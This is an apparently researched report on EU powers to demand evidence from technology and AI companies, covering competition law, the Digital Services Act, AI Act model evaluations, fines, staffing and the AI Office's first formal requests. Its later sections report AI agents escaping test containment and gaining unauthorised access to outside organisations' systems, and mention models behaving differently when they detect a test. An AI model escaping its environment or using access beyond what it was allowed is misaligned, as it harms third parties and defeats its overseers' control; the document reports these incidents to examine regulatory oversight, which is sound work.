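Destroying evidence during an inspection is a separate breach. When Commission officials inspected the American company International Flavors & Fragrances (IFF) in March 2023, they discovered that a senior employee, after learning of the inspection, had deleted WhatsApp messages exchanged with a competitor. In June 2024 the Commission fined IFF €15.9 million, having halved the fine because the company admitted the breach and helped to recover the messages. Because the Commission punished the company for one person's deletions, employers have a strong reason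 to tell staff not to delete messages during an inspection.

### What the Digital Services Act added

Under the DSA, the Commission directly supervises very large platforms and search engines, meaning those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 67 again lets it seek information by simple request or by decision. The Commission can also seek information from other businesses and professionals who may reasonably know about a suspected infringement, including a platform's auditors.

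Under Article 69, the Commission can inspect a platform's premises, copy its records and require explanations of its algorithms and data handling. Outside experts may accompany the officials. For routine monitoring, Article 72 allows the Commission to order a platform to give access to its databases and algorithms and to keep documents that officials may need later. An order to keep documents fills the gap left by the British offence of destroying documents, because it puts the company on notice from a definite date.

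Article 74 of the Digital Services Act allows fines of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover for breaking the Act's main rules, and up to 1% for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, refused inspections or disobeying an order under Article 72. It is stricter than competition law in one respect: a platform may decline to answer a simple request, but it can be fined for an incomplete answer. Daily penalties can reach 5% of average daily turnover, as in competition law.

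The Digital Markets Act, a companion law for the largest technology companies, also expressly mentions testing. According to Better Regulation's *Article 21 Requests for information*, the Commission may require access to data and algorithms and information about tests, along with explanations of them. This wording is much closer to what a safety regulator would want than the 2003 regulation's general reference to "necessary information".

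### Requests about AI on large platforms

In March 2024, soon after the DSA took effect, the Commission sent questions about generative AI to several platforms and search engines, including Microsoft's Bing. It asked about risks such as deepfakes and false answers to voters. The Commission considered Microsoft's reply incomplete, and in May it issued a decision giving the company ten days to produce internal documents and data about Bing's AI features. Microsoft faced fines and daily penalties if it didn't comply.

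The Commission acted faster against TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded users for watching videos. In April 2024 it gave TikTok 24 hours to supply its assessment of the app's risks. When the assessment did not arrive, the Commission opened a formal case, ordered TikTok to hand it over, and warned that it might suspend the rewards programme. TikTok suspended the programme two days later and in August made a binding promise not to bring it back in the EU. The threat of suspension probably mattered more than the threat of a fine, much as an idle reactor is the main worry for a British nuclear operator at a hold point.

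X, Elon Musk's social network, has been the Commission's hardest case. The Commission sent X its first DSA request in October 2023 and opened a formal investigation that December. In January 2025 it demanded internal documents about how X recommended posts, and ordered X to preserve documents about any changes to its recommendation algorithms until the end of the year. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, the first penalty under the DSA, for misleading users with its blue checkmarks, keeping an inadequate ad archive and obstructing researchers' access to public data.

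At about the same time, users were asking X's chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that they produced at least 23,000 sexual abuse images of children. On 8 January 2026 the Commission ordered X to keep all its internal documents and data about Grok until the end of 2026. Later that month it opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed the risks before adding Grok's features to the network, and had sent the Commission the report the DSA required.

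The preservation order suited that question because X's internal records could show what its staff knew before the launch, and a company facing a scandal might be tempted to delete them. The Commission still has to demand and read the records. The DSA gave it authority over X as a platform, so the Commission was better placed to examine how X deployed Grok than how Grok's developer trained the underlying model.

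X has since cooperated on some matters while fighting the fine. In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's proposed measures to correct the infringements behind the fine (Boursorama, *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025*, 2026). In September the US Justice Department applied to support X's challenge in the General Court, and the Commission said it would defend its decision (Cook and Chan, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, 2026). In early December Vergnolle still described the Grok investigation as a critical test of whether the Commission could enforce the Act.

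### How long the cases took

| Case | Starting point | Outcome | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualcomm | First requests, 2010 | €242m fine, July 2019 | About 9 years |
| Meta (Facebook Marketplace) | First demand for internal documents, March 2019 | €798m fine, November 2024 | 5 years 8 months |
| X | First request, October 2023 | €120m fine, December 2025 | 2 years 2 months |
| Temu | First request, June 2024 | €200m fine, spring 2026 | About 2 years |
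| TikTok Lite | First request, April 2024 | Binding promise, August 2024 | Under 4 months |
| Grok on X | Preservation order, January 2026 | Still under investigation in early December 2026 | 11 months so far |

DWF's *Actualites nouvelles technologies* (2026) reports the fine on the shopping platform Temu. The DSA cases have been quicker than the two competition cases, although they often raise narrower questions. A missing risk assessment is much easier to prove than a competition violation, which requires officials to define a market and show how a company's conduct affected it.

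These periods overstate how long it takes to get evidence. Microsoft had ten days to answer the decision about Bing, and Meta supplied almost a million documents within four months of the revised orders. The Commission spent most of the remaining time analysing evidence, hearing the companies' replies and writing decisions that could withstand a legal challenge. Even in two years, a developer may replace an AI model several times. A regulator worried about a model already in use would need the power to restrict it during the investigation.

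## What the EU AI Office can demand

Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents and information from the provider of a general-purpose AI model (Article 91) and test the model itself (Article 92). In July 2026 the EU added Article 75a, which allows on-site inspections, but it covers AI systems rather than models. A system is the product people use, such as the ChatGPT app, and the model is the trained network it runs on.

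The Act applies to any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, even one based outside the EU (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A request can therefore cover test logs that a company keeps in California.

### Requests for documents and information

Under Article 91, the Commission can ask for the documentation a provider has drawn up under Articles 53 and 55. Article 53 applies to general-purpose models. The law firm Wilson Sonsini lists the main documents as technical documentation, information for businesses that build on the model, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. Article 55 covers only those with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. Their providers must also evaluate the models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack.

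A developer writes this documentation knowing that the regulator may read it, so it is likely to contain a tidy account of the tests rather than the logs. The Commission can request the logs under the second part of Article 91, which covers "any additional information that is necessary" to assess whether the provider complies with the Act.

The article doesn't define "necessary". In the competition case about Meta's search terms, the General Court accepted that officials need only reasonably suppose that the results might help them. If judges read the AI Act the same way, the Commission will have to connect its request to a duty under the Act, but it won't have to suspect a breach. Making that connection should be easy for logs from a test of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, because Article 55 requires the provider to evaluate such risks. It would be harder for a less capable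 model to which Article 55 does not apply. For now, providers may also resist requests about models placed on the market before 2 August 2025, since they generally have until 2 August 2027 to bring those models into compliance.

The Act's scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the Commission, can also ask it to request information. The panel must give its reasons, and the information must be necessary for the panel's tasks and proportionate to them.

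Before sending a request, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. This can help officials learn what records exist and what the company calls them, so they can write a more precise request, but it also alerts the company to what interests them. The AI Office already holds less formal "technical compliance dialogues" with developers. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes these as the Commission's first choice for assessing compliance, and suggests that it will use formal powers when these dialogues are not enough. The Act sets no fine for declining a dialogue.

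A request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline, and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Article 91 doesn't specify the length of the deadline. Unlike competition law, it also doesn't divide requests into voluntary and compulsory ones. The AI Office nevertheless titled its first requests "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

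The provider or its representative must answer. If the provider is a company, this means the people whom the law or the company's own statutes authorise to represent it. A lawyer may send the answer, but under the text on the European Commission's website, the company remains fully responsible for any errors, so it can't avoid a fine by blaming its law firm.

Only the developer has to answer a request under Article 91. The Commission cannot use the article to demand notes that only an outside evaluator holds, or records from a former employee or the data centre where the model runs. The EU chose a narrower power for AI models than in the Digital Services Act, which also allows requests to other businesses that may know about a suspected infringement.

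The Commission can also decide which companies to question most. Many developers have signed its Code of Practice, a set of voluntary commitments for meeting the Act's requirements. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) reports that, under the Commission's guidelines, companies that have not signed can expect more requests and will have to give more detail. Christoph names Meta as the most prominent company that has not signed.

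### When the Commission may test a model

The European Commission's *Article 92* sets out two grounds on which the AI Office may evaluate a model. It may check a provider's compliance only if the information it gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. It may also evaluate a model with systemic risk to investigate that risk at EU level, particularly after a formal alert from the scientific panel. In either case, the Office must first consult the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which represents the member states, but it does not need the Board's consent.

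The second ground is more useful in an emergency. After a serious incident, the AI Office could test the model without first waiting for written answers and explaining why they were inadequate. An alert from the panel would strengthen its case, but the wording does not require one.

The Commission may request access to the model through an API, an interface that lets software query the model, or by other technical means, and the access can include source code. The request must state its legal basis, purpose, reasons and deadline, and the fine for refusing. The AI Office may again hold a dialogue first, this time to learn about the company's internal testing, safeguards and procedures for reducing risk.

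The Act gives the AI Office broader access to source code than it gives the authorities that supervise high-risk AI systems. Under Article 74, those authorities can see the source code only if they need it to assess the system and other checks have failed or proved insufficient. Article 92 has no such condition for an investigation of systemic risk.

### What access can include

The European Commission's Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 sets out the practical details. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, it took effect on 10 August 2026, eight days after the AI Office gained its enforcement powers.

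The Commission may demand every level of access to the model that the provider gives its own employees, and more. It can ask for source code, model weights, access to the computers that host the model, and the ability to inspect and alter the system's state while using it. The provider must ensure that no technical or other restriction materially impedes the evaluation. The Commission can also specify how fast the connection must be, which matters if evaluators need to run thousands of tests and the provider normally limits how many requests a customer can send.

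Ordinary customers often reach a model through filters that block dangerous questions and answers, so a test through the same route may show only that the filters work. Evaluators with internal access can switch off the filters to test what the model itself can do, or examine its internal calculations for signs that it behaves differently when it detects a test.

Access under Article 92 must be appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation, so a developer could object to handing over its weights if the Commission could run the same test through an API. Because the article is about access to the model, an evaluator with an employee's access to a model would not automatically have the same access to emails, meeting notes or Slack. The Commission would need to request those under Article 91.

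The Commission may require the provider to disable any logging that could record what the evaluators do, as far as this is necessary to keep the evaluation confidential and reliable. If a provider could read the test questions, it could train its model to answer them well, or work out what the evaluators suspect. But the same logs help a provider detect theft, so it would have good reason to worry if asked to switch them off while outsiders have access to its weights. The two sides would then have to find another way to record who had access. The regulation allows this, because it doesn't require the Commission to have logging disabled in every case.

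### Independent experts

The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out an evaluation. It may choose them from applicants to a public call, from a standing list, or directly from the scientific panel. The panel has 60 members and first met shortly before enforcement began, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*.

Experts must be independent of AI developers. In judging independence, the Commission must consider any shared ownership, management, staff or resources, any earlier appointment to evaluate models for the Commission, and any contracts with the provider or its competitors over at least the previous 12 months. Each expert must declare their interests. A provider may object to an expert in writing, but the Commission can remove the expert on that basis only if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert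 fails the criteria. This high standard makes it harder for a provider to delay an evaluation by repeatedly challenging its experts.

These rules, as written, are stricter than the British ones for skilled persons, where the firm under review usually proposes the reviewer. They may be difficult to apply, since METR and Apollo Research have both had agreements with developers in the past year. The regulation requires the Commission to consider such contracts but not to reject everyone who has one, so it could still appoint either group if it thought their expertise outweighed the conflict of interest.

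### Confidentiality and the right to reply

The confidentiality duty in Article 78 of the Act, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers more than trade secrets. The European Commission's *Recital 167* adds public and national security, the integrity of criminal and administrative proceedings, and classified information. These protections matter for AI evidence because a transcript containing a model's instructions for making a weapon would be dangerous to publish even if it had no commercial value.

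Once the Commission has opened proceedings that could lead to a fine, it may set a deadline for the company to justify its confidentiality claim for each document or part of a document, supply a redacted version and briefly describe what it removed. If the company fails to do so, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. If the Commission rejects a claim, it must give the company a week to object before disclosing the information. It can then overrule the objection in a reasoned decision, but must wait at least another week before disclosure.

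Article 94 gives providers the procedural rights in the EU's general law on product supervision. RGPD's *Article 94* summarises these as the rights to know about proceedings that affect them, present their views and challenge decisions. Before the Commission fines a provider, it must send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The reply may not exceed 50 pages, excluding proportionate annexes of evidence. The 21-day minimum doesn't apply to requests for information, which could have a shorter deadline.

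The provider can also see the evidence against it. The Commission must supply redacted copies of the documents mentioned in its findings. A few of the provider's outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may normally read the full file, on condition that they don't share it with the provider. This lets the provider defend itself without learning a competitor's secrets.

The Commission has five years from an infringement to impose a fine, and five more to enforce the fine once it is final. Each request for information, request for access or invitation to a structured dialogue restarts the first period. If a developer gave a misleading answer in October 2026, the Commission would normally have until October 2031 to fine it. Another request about the matter in October 2030 would move the limit to October 2035. The limit could not move beyond October 2036, except to make up for time spent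 in court. These limits allow for slow investigations, but a model may be obsolete long before they expire.

### The fine for refusing

Article 101 of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same ceiling applies whether the provider broke the Act's main rules, ignored a request under Article 91, gave an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer, or refused access for an evaluation. The provider must have acted intentionally or negligently, so the Commission cannot fine it for a mistake that reasonable care would not have prevented.

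Article 101 lists ignoring a request or refusing access alongside breaches of the Act, so the same maximum fine applies. Christoph is wrong to give a lower maximum for these failures, of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million. Those figures match Article 99(5), which covers misleading information about AI systems.

Christoph calculates that 3% of the turnover of Alphabet, Google's parent company, would exceed €9 billion. A 1% limit would be about €3 billion. The €15 million figure matters only for providers with a turnover below €500 million, since 3% of any larger turnover is more than €15 million. It means that a start-up with an advanced model and few sales can't treat the fine as trivial.

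Article 101 also refers to "periodic penalty payments", the daily penalties that competition law uses to make a company answer. It sets out what the Commission must consider when fixing the amount, but it sets no maximum rate and doesn't give the Commission the power to impose them. The Implementing Regulation mentions them in its rules on time limits but doesn't grant that power either. Unless a court reads the power into the text, the Commission can impose only the one-off fine.

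The AI Act's lack of a daily penalty matters most when a refusal lasts a long time. Under competition law, a company with a turnover of €300 billion could be fined €3 billion for refusing to answer, plus about €41 million a day. The AI Act allows a larger initial fine, up to €9 billion, but after about five months of refusal the possible total under competition law would be higher. The Commission can consider how long an infringement lasted when it sets a fine under the AI Act, but the fine cannot exceed 3% of turnover. The Commission could perhaps send a new request and fine the company again, but it would have to repeat the whole procedure.

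A developer may fear losing its market more than paying a fine. Under Article 93, the Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model if this is needed to address a breach or a serious systemic risk. The Implementing Regulation adds urgent interim measures, which can include keeping a model off the market before proceedings begin. The Commission needs initial evidence of an infringement and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest covered by the Act to impose these measures. A developer might challenge the Commission's authority to create this power in a regulation adopted to set procedures for evaluations and fines.

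This is weaker than a British nuclear hold point, because an AI developer can release a model without the Commission's permission, and the Commission must then find grounds to stop it. If the developer withholds evidence of danger, the Commission could face the same Catch-22 as the US nuclear regulator at Davis-Besse.

### Inspections under Article 75a

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, gave the AI Office much more conventional investigative powers over some AI systems. Article 75(1) defines these systems in two parts.

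It covers a system built on a general-purpose model if the same provider, or another company in the same group, developed both. The ChatGPT app is an example, because OpenAI makes the app and the model. A customer-service chatbot that an airline builds on OpenAI's model is not, and a national authority would normally supervise it. Four groups of systems are excluded from this first part:

- systems related to products under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I to the Act, such as machinery;
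- certain safety systems for critical infrastructure;
- systems that police, border authorities or financial institutions provide, where Article 74(6) assigns them to another supervisor;
- certain systems used in the administration of justice.

The definition also covers any AI system that is, or is built into, a very large online platform or search engine under the Digital Services Act. The four exclusions do not apply to these systems. The Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*), so ChatGPT falls under both parts of the definition. Under either part, the AI Office supervises the provider. It supervises a business that uses the system only if that business is also the provider or belongs to the provider's group.

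For these systems, the AI Office can seek information by simple request or by decision, as in competition law. It can inspect remotely or on site, enter business premises, examine and copy records on any medium, and seal rooms or files during the inspection. Officials can ask staff for spoken or written explanations and record the answers. The AI Office can also order a company to explain its system and to keep any data or documents needed to check compliance.

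If a company resists an inspection, national authorities must help the AI Office, with the police if necessary. Some countries require a judge's permission to enter business premises. The judge may check that the planned measures are neither arbitrary nor excessive, and may ask why the AI Office suspects an infringement. The judge may not demand the AI Office's case file or decide whether the inspection is necessary. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can rule on the legality of the AI Office's decision.

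Officials can enter only premises in the EU. They could visit an American developer's office in Dublin but not its headquarters in San Francisco. This limit may matter less for digital records than for physical ones, because officials can examine data stored on any medium, and staff in Dublin may be able to open files held in California. It matters more for questioning people, because the engineers who ran a safety test are likely to work at headquarters.

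The powers over models and systems compare as follows:

| | Models (Articles 91 and 92) | Systems covered by Article 75(1) |
|---|---|---|
| Written demands | Request to the provider | Simple request or decision |
| Technical access | Up to an employee's level of access or beyond, including weights | Access to the system, with explanations |
| Source code | Can form part of an evaluation | High-risk systems only, after other checks prove insufficient |
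| Entry to premises | No express power | Business premises in the EU |
| Questions to staff | No express power | During an inspection |
| Order to keep documents | No express power | Yes |
| Maximum fine for refusal | 3% of turnover or €15 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million for disobeying a decision |
| Daily penalty | None created | Up to 5% of average daily turnover |

McNeil (2026), in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, reports that the Commission reserves the right to interview AI companies' staff during investigations. Article 75a supports this for AI systems. For models, the Commission can invite an engineer to talk, but Articles 91 and 92 don't require the engineer to attend, and Article 101 sets no penalty for staying away. The Commission has also opened a confidential channel for whistle-blowers at AI companies, which may help it learn what staff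 know if they choose to come forward.

The AI Office has stronger powers to investigate AI systems than to investigate the models underlying them, although the duty to assess and reduce catastrophic risks falls on model providers. The rules that now apply to systems mainly require labels on AI-generated content and ban certain harmful uses. The EU has postponed most of the requirements for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028. The AI Office can therefore enter a company's premises to investigate a chatbot's missing label, but has no express power to enter them to investigate whether the underlying model could help someone build a biological weapon.

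Officials might find evidence about the model while inspecting the product. Under Article 75a, they may use the information they collect only for the purposes of the AI Act, which include supervising models. But they must tell the company the subject and purpose of an inspection, and a court would probably object if they used a question about labels as a pretext for investigating the model.

### Whether these powers are enough

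Christoph calls the powers over models among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over frontier AI. Their main strength is that Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a model directly instead of relying on the company's description of it. This is like inspecting the metal of the Davis-Besse reactor instead of reading FirstEnergy's work orders. If a developer reports that its model can't carry out a certain cyberattack, the Commission can test that claim by prompting the model to attempt the attack.

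In the months before August, the AI Office and its outside evaluators struggled to get access to some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* (2026). The Commission's power to demand access for an evaluation under Article 92 should also solve this problem, because the company can no longer simply decline.

The powers are much weaker for finding out what people at the company knew. A test can show that a model is dangerous, but not whether an engineer warned about it before release or why a manager overruled the warning. The Commission can request the relevant messages under Article 91 if it can describe them well enough, but it can't make the engineer explain them, and it can't search the office if the company says they don't exist. It also has no express power to order a company to keep records it hasn't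 yet requested. A company that deleted material after receiving a request would risk a fine for failing to supply it, but an earlier deletion might go unnoticed.

Starting with these lighter powers is defensible, because most developers have cooperated with the AI Office in its dialogues and an inspection might make them more guarded. British health and safety inspectors who can compel answers are also told to consider asking first. But the companies they negotiate with know that the inspectors can enter the building, and the AI Office would lose little by having the same power in reserve. The EU has already written inspection powers for AI systems, with safeguards for the companies, so it could extend them to models without designing a new procedure.

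### Who will read the evidence

The unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 staff in late July 2026, according to The Next Web. Politis reports that this unit and the regulation and compliance unit have 71 staff combined. McNeil reports that the AI Office is adding 38 people, but Politis says the Commission expects about 40 posts to become available during 2027, so most of the new staff may not arrive soon. In October, Uuk cited a *New York Times* report that the safety unit had only about 40 people.

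Staffing has grown slowly. In December 2024 the AI Office had about 85 staff, around 30 of whom worked on implementing the Act, according to *Getting serious about AI rules* (Voss, 2024). Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted more than 200. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited by Christoph, recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

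Pay is one obstacle to hiring. The AI Office's job advertisements offered between $55,000 and $120,000 a year in autumn 2025, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, while technical staff at leading AI companies can earn more than $1 million. EU staff pay little tax, but this narrows the gap only slightly. Recruits must also be EU citizens, and some candidates accept other jobs during the months that hiring takes. Applications for lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but the Commission did not announce its appointee, Oxford professor Alessandro Abate, until around the time enforcement began in 2026.

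Britain's AI Security Institute tests advanced models but has no comparable law to enforce, so it cannot demand access to them. In August 2025 it had about 250 staff, far more than the EU had to use the power it was about to gain. For many technical roles, the institute can hire people of almost any nationality and pay more than the usual civil service rates.

In May 2026 five members of the European Parliament from different political groups warned the Commission that the AI Office's resources did not match its tasks. In response, the Digital Omnibus required "adequate resources" for the AI Office, but it did not change the EU's budget procedure, so the clause does not guarantee any posts. Its preamble also calls for enough permanent staff with technical expertise, but the posts the Commission advertised that summer were contract positions.

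The Omnibus also gave the AI Office more work by making it responsible for the AI systems in Article 75(1). For those systems, it can recover the full cost of its supervision, including staff costs, from a company that has broken the rules. Articles 91 and 92 have no similar provision, so the Commission must pay for model evaluations itself, whereas a British bank normally pays for its own skilled-person review.

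Having a small staff makes it harder for the AI Office to check answers than to ask questions. One official can draft a request that obliges a developer to compile thousands of pages, and the developer has a reason to answer carefully because it can be fined for a misleading answer. But the Office's staff still have to notice when a test was badly designed or a result is missing. Outside experts could do some of that reading, if the Commission can find enough independent ones.

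## The AI Office's first requests to developers

The EU AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, but for the first year the AI Office could not fine a company for withholding information. It relied on talks, and the largest developers told it less than it wanted. Since August 2026 it has sent formal requests to more than 30 companies. It has also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that broke into other organisations' systems during tests.

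### Talks without powers in spring 2026

In March 2026 an AI Office official said that some smaller developers had been forthcoming but larger ones were hesitant to share information (Bertuzzi, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*, 2026). The larger developers were even hesitant to share the summary of training data, which the Act already required developers to publish for new models. Because the AI Office had no power to fine anyone, it could do little more than repeat its requests.

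The Commission had similar trouble getting access to models. That spring it wanted access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos because officials worried about the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws. LaCasse reports in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* that on 6 May the AI Office's director, Lucilla Sioli, told a committee of the European Parliament that talks with Anthropic had not led to access. The AI Office had analysed Mythos anyway, presumably from what Anthropic and others had published, and judged its capabilities significant. Anthropic also turned down a meeting with members of the Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice.

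OpenAI, by contrast, offered the Commission access to a new model with similar abilities within days of the hearing. George Osborne, the former British chancellor who led the talks for OpenAI, said the aim was to help defend European institutions and infrastructure. Such access is useful, but it doesn't replace a legal power to demand information. A security team that uses a model to find holes in its own network learns what the model can do, but very little about how the developer tested it or what worried the developer's staff.

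Anthropic did offer ENISA access to Mythos, according to Pisonero Hernández of the news service Agence Europe. At the end of May, Commission officials were due to visit San Francisco to ask for access for the EU (Bloomberg Law's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026)). But both companies could decide who got access and on what terms.

Officials repeatedly reminded developers that this would change in August. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that information requests and, where necessary, access to models would then "become mandatory". A developer could therefore agree terms early, or reasonably wait for a formal demand, which would come with legal limits on what officials could do with the information.

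### The August requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began, according to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers. Two days later, a Commission spokesman said more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests, as Borak reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026). The Commission did not name them, but Virkkunen later confirmed that they included Chinese start-ups.

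Press accounts differ on which companies had to answer which questions. A Reuters report, carried in Dunya News' *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026), says more than 30 companies received questions about safety and security, with copyright questions following later. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) summarises a report by the news site Euractiv, which interviewed Virkkunen. Euractiv reported that only selected developers of the most advanced models received the security questions, while more than 30 companies received separate copyright requests. Euractiv's version is more likely to be right. Mätzler also says that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their safety and cybersecurity duties under Article 55.

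The questions for the most advanced developers covered three subjects:

- **Security:** how the company protects its models and physical infrastructure, and how it would stop a person or another AI system from stealing a model.
- **Outside evaluation:** what access it gives to external evaluators, and what it does about their safety recommendations.
- **Monitoring:** how it tracks the use of a model after release.

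Virkkunen told the Act's scientific panel in October that the security questions also covered whether models run in environments they cannot escape, as Constantin reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). The copyright requests covered compliance with European copyright law, including the summary of training data that larger developers had been slow to share in the spring.

Officials may learn the most from the question about evaluators' recommendations. A company can answer a general question about security with a well-written policy, but it can less easily be vague about what it did after an evaluator told it to fix a particular fault. Where evaluators have published their findings, officials can compare them with the company's answer.

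Virkkunen said some developers did not receive the security requests because the Commission had recently been in close dialogue with them. That is a sensible way to use a small staff, and it rewards companies that talk to the Commission. But the fine for a misleading answer applies to formal requests, so the Commission could not use that provision to fine a developer that gave an incomplete account of its tests in a dialogue.

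Developers had some warning that their relationship with the AI Office would become more formal. In August, WSGR Data Advisor (2026) advised them to decide who would be responsible for answering a request and to arrange legal review and accuracy checks. The AI Office also opened a complaint tool and a reporting channel for businesses that build on other companies' models, so it now has sources besides the developers.

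### Questions about agents that escaped from tests

In July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had breached the model-hosting company Hugging Face. The agents were "under evaluation" at the time, according to *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), in which the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI summarises its findings. Anthropic disclosed that one of its Claude models had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

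Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), which first reported the story on 14 October. The Commission has not published its reasons, but its questions suggest what was missing. In November, the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* disclosed that the Commission had asked both companies about every instance in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had since changed in their risk assessment and their safety and security practices.

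The word "every" matters most because a company that reports voluntarily can choose which incidents to disclose. Once it receives a formal request for all of them, it has to search for any others, and it can be fined if it carelessly leaves one out. At a special meeting on 9 October, experts from the scientific panel had warned Virkkunen that many incidents might be going unreported, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays the Euronews report.

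The panel also contributed questions to the two requests. Its members include Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of Apollo Research, which is assessing OpenAI's models from inside the company. People with that experience are likely to know what to ask, but they may want to stay on good terms with a company that gives them access. Members declare their interests, though the Commission's November statement does not identify which members suggested questions.

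Developers other than OpenAI and Anthropic have also had such incidents. In September, Google said that a Gemini model had accessed three real companies' systems during a cybersecurity test, as Soares reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026). Borak lists Meta's models among those involved in recent hacking incidents. The Commission's November statement mentions incident requests only to OpenAI and Anthropic.

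### The position in December 2026

Both companies have replied. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson answered that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, as Stanciuc reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026). Opening proceedings would be a step towards a possible fine but would not mean that either company had broken the law.

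The replies arrived within two months, whereas most of the Commission's platform cases have taken years. The Commission has not published the requests, the replies or any refusals, so outsiders can't tell whether the companies supplied test logs or only a written summary, or declined to answer some questions. In the spring, by contrast, an official had openly told the European Parliament that Anthropic had not provided access. Formal powers have probably given the AI Office more information, but the public now knows less about which companies are cooperating.

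### Whether the Act covers a test that goes wrong

The main legal objection to any fine comes from Article 2(8) of the AI Act, which excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on an AI system or model before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service. Legal experts told Euronews that both incidents fell within this exemption because they happened during testing, before the models reached the EU market. Bot Mutiny reports that Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, thought it "a bit of a stretch" to say that an agent enters service by escaping from a test.

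The Act's definitions support Scannell's argument. A company places a model on the market when it first supplies the model for distribution or use in the EU as part of a commercial activity. It puts a system into service when it supplies the system for first use for its intended purpose. A developer whose agent escapes has not supplied it to anyone. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

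The Commission has two possible answers. The first came from an official who told Euronews anonymously that the Commission will not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The official cited the Hugging Face breach, which affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory.

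That comparison is a good reason to have a law on escaped agents, but it doesn't show that the AI Act is such a law. Article 2(8) depends on whether the company has released the model, and an accident is not a release. The closest support for applying the Act is the article's last sentence, "Testing in real world conditions shall not be covered by that exclusion." An agent attacking a real company is in the real world, but the Act defines this kind of testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data and check that the system meets the Act's requirements. An accidental escape fits this description of a planned trial badly.

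The second answer is that the incidents could count as a failure by the developer to assess risk during internal research, according to people familiar with the matter who spoke to Bloomberg. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks that "may stem from the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of those models. The reference to development would have little effect if developers could ignore everything that happened before release. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists loss of control among the risks developers must address.

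Other parts of the Act also apply before release. The European Commission points out in its enforcement guidance that companies must notify it once they realise the model they are building will rank among the most advanced. Virkkunen told Reuters that the law covers a model's entire lifecycle.

A developer could reply that Article 55 applies only to general-purpose AI models, and that the definition excludes models still in development. On that reading, a company has to give the Commission an assessment of a model's development risks only once it releases the model. The Commission could still have a good case if the model that escaped later went on sale in the EU, because the escape would be evidence of whether the company had assessed the risk properly. If the company never released that model, the Commission would have to show that the same poor practices affected models already on the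 market. The Commission has asked what the companies have changed since the incidents, and their answers could help it show this.

The risk-assessment argument is therefore stronger than the comparison with a virus, because it doesn't require a court to treat an accident as a release. It may also help with timing. OpenAI disclosed its breach in July, before the Commission could fine AI developers, so the company could object to a fine for the breach itself. It would be harder to object to a fine for an inadequate risk assessment that was still in use after 2 August.

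A court would first have to establish which models were involved and when each reached the EU market, since the exemption does not cover tests after release. It would then have to decide whether an escape that causes harm in the EU ends the exemption, and whether the duty to assess development risks applies to a model before its release. No court has ruled on either question.

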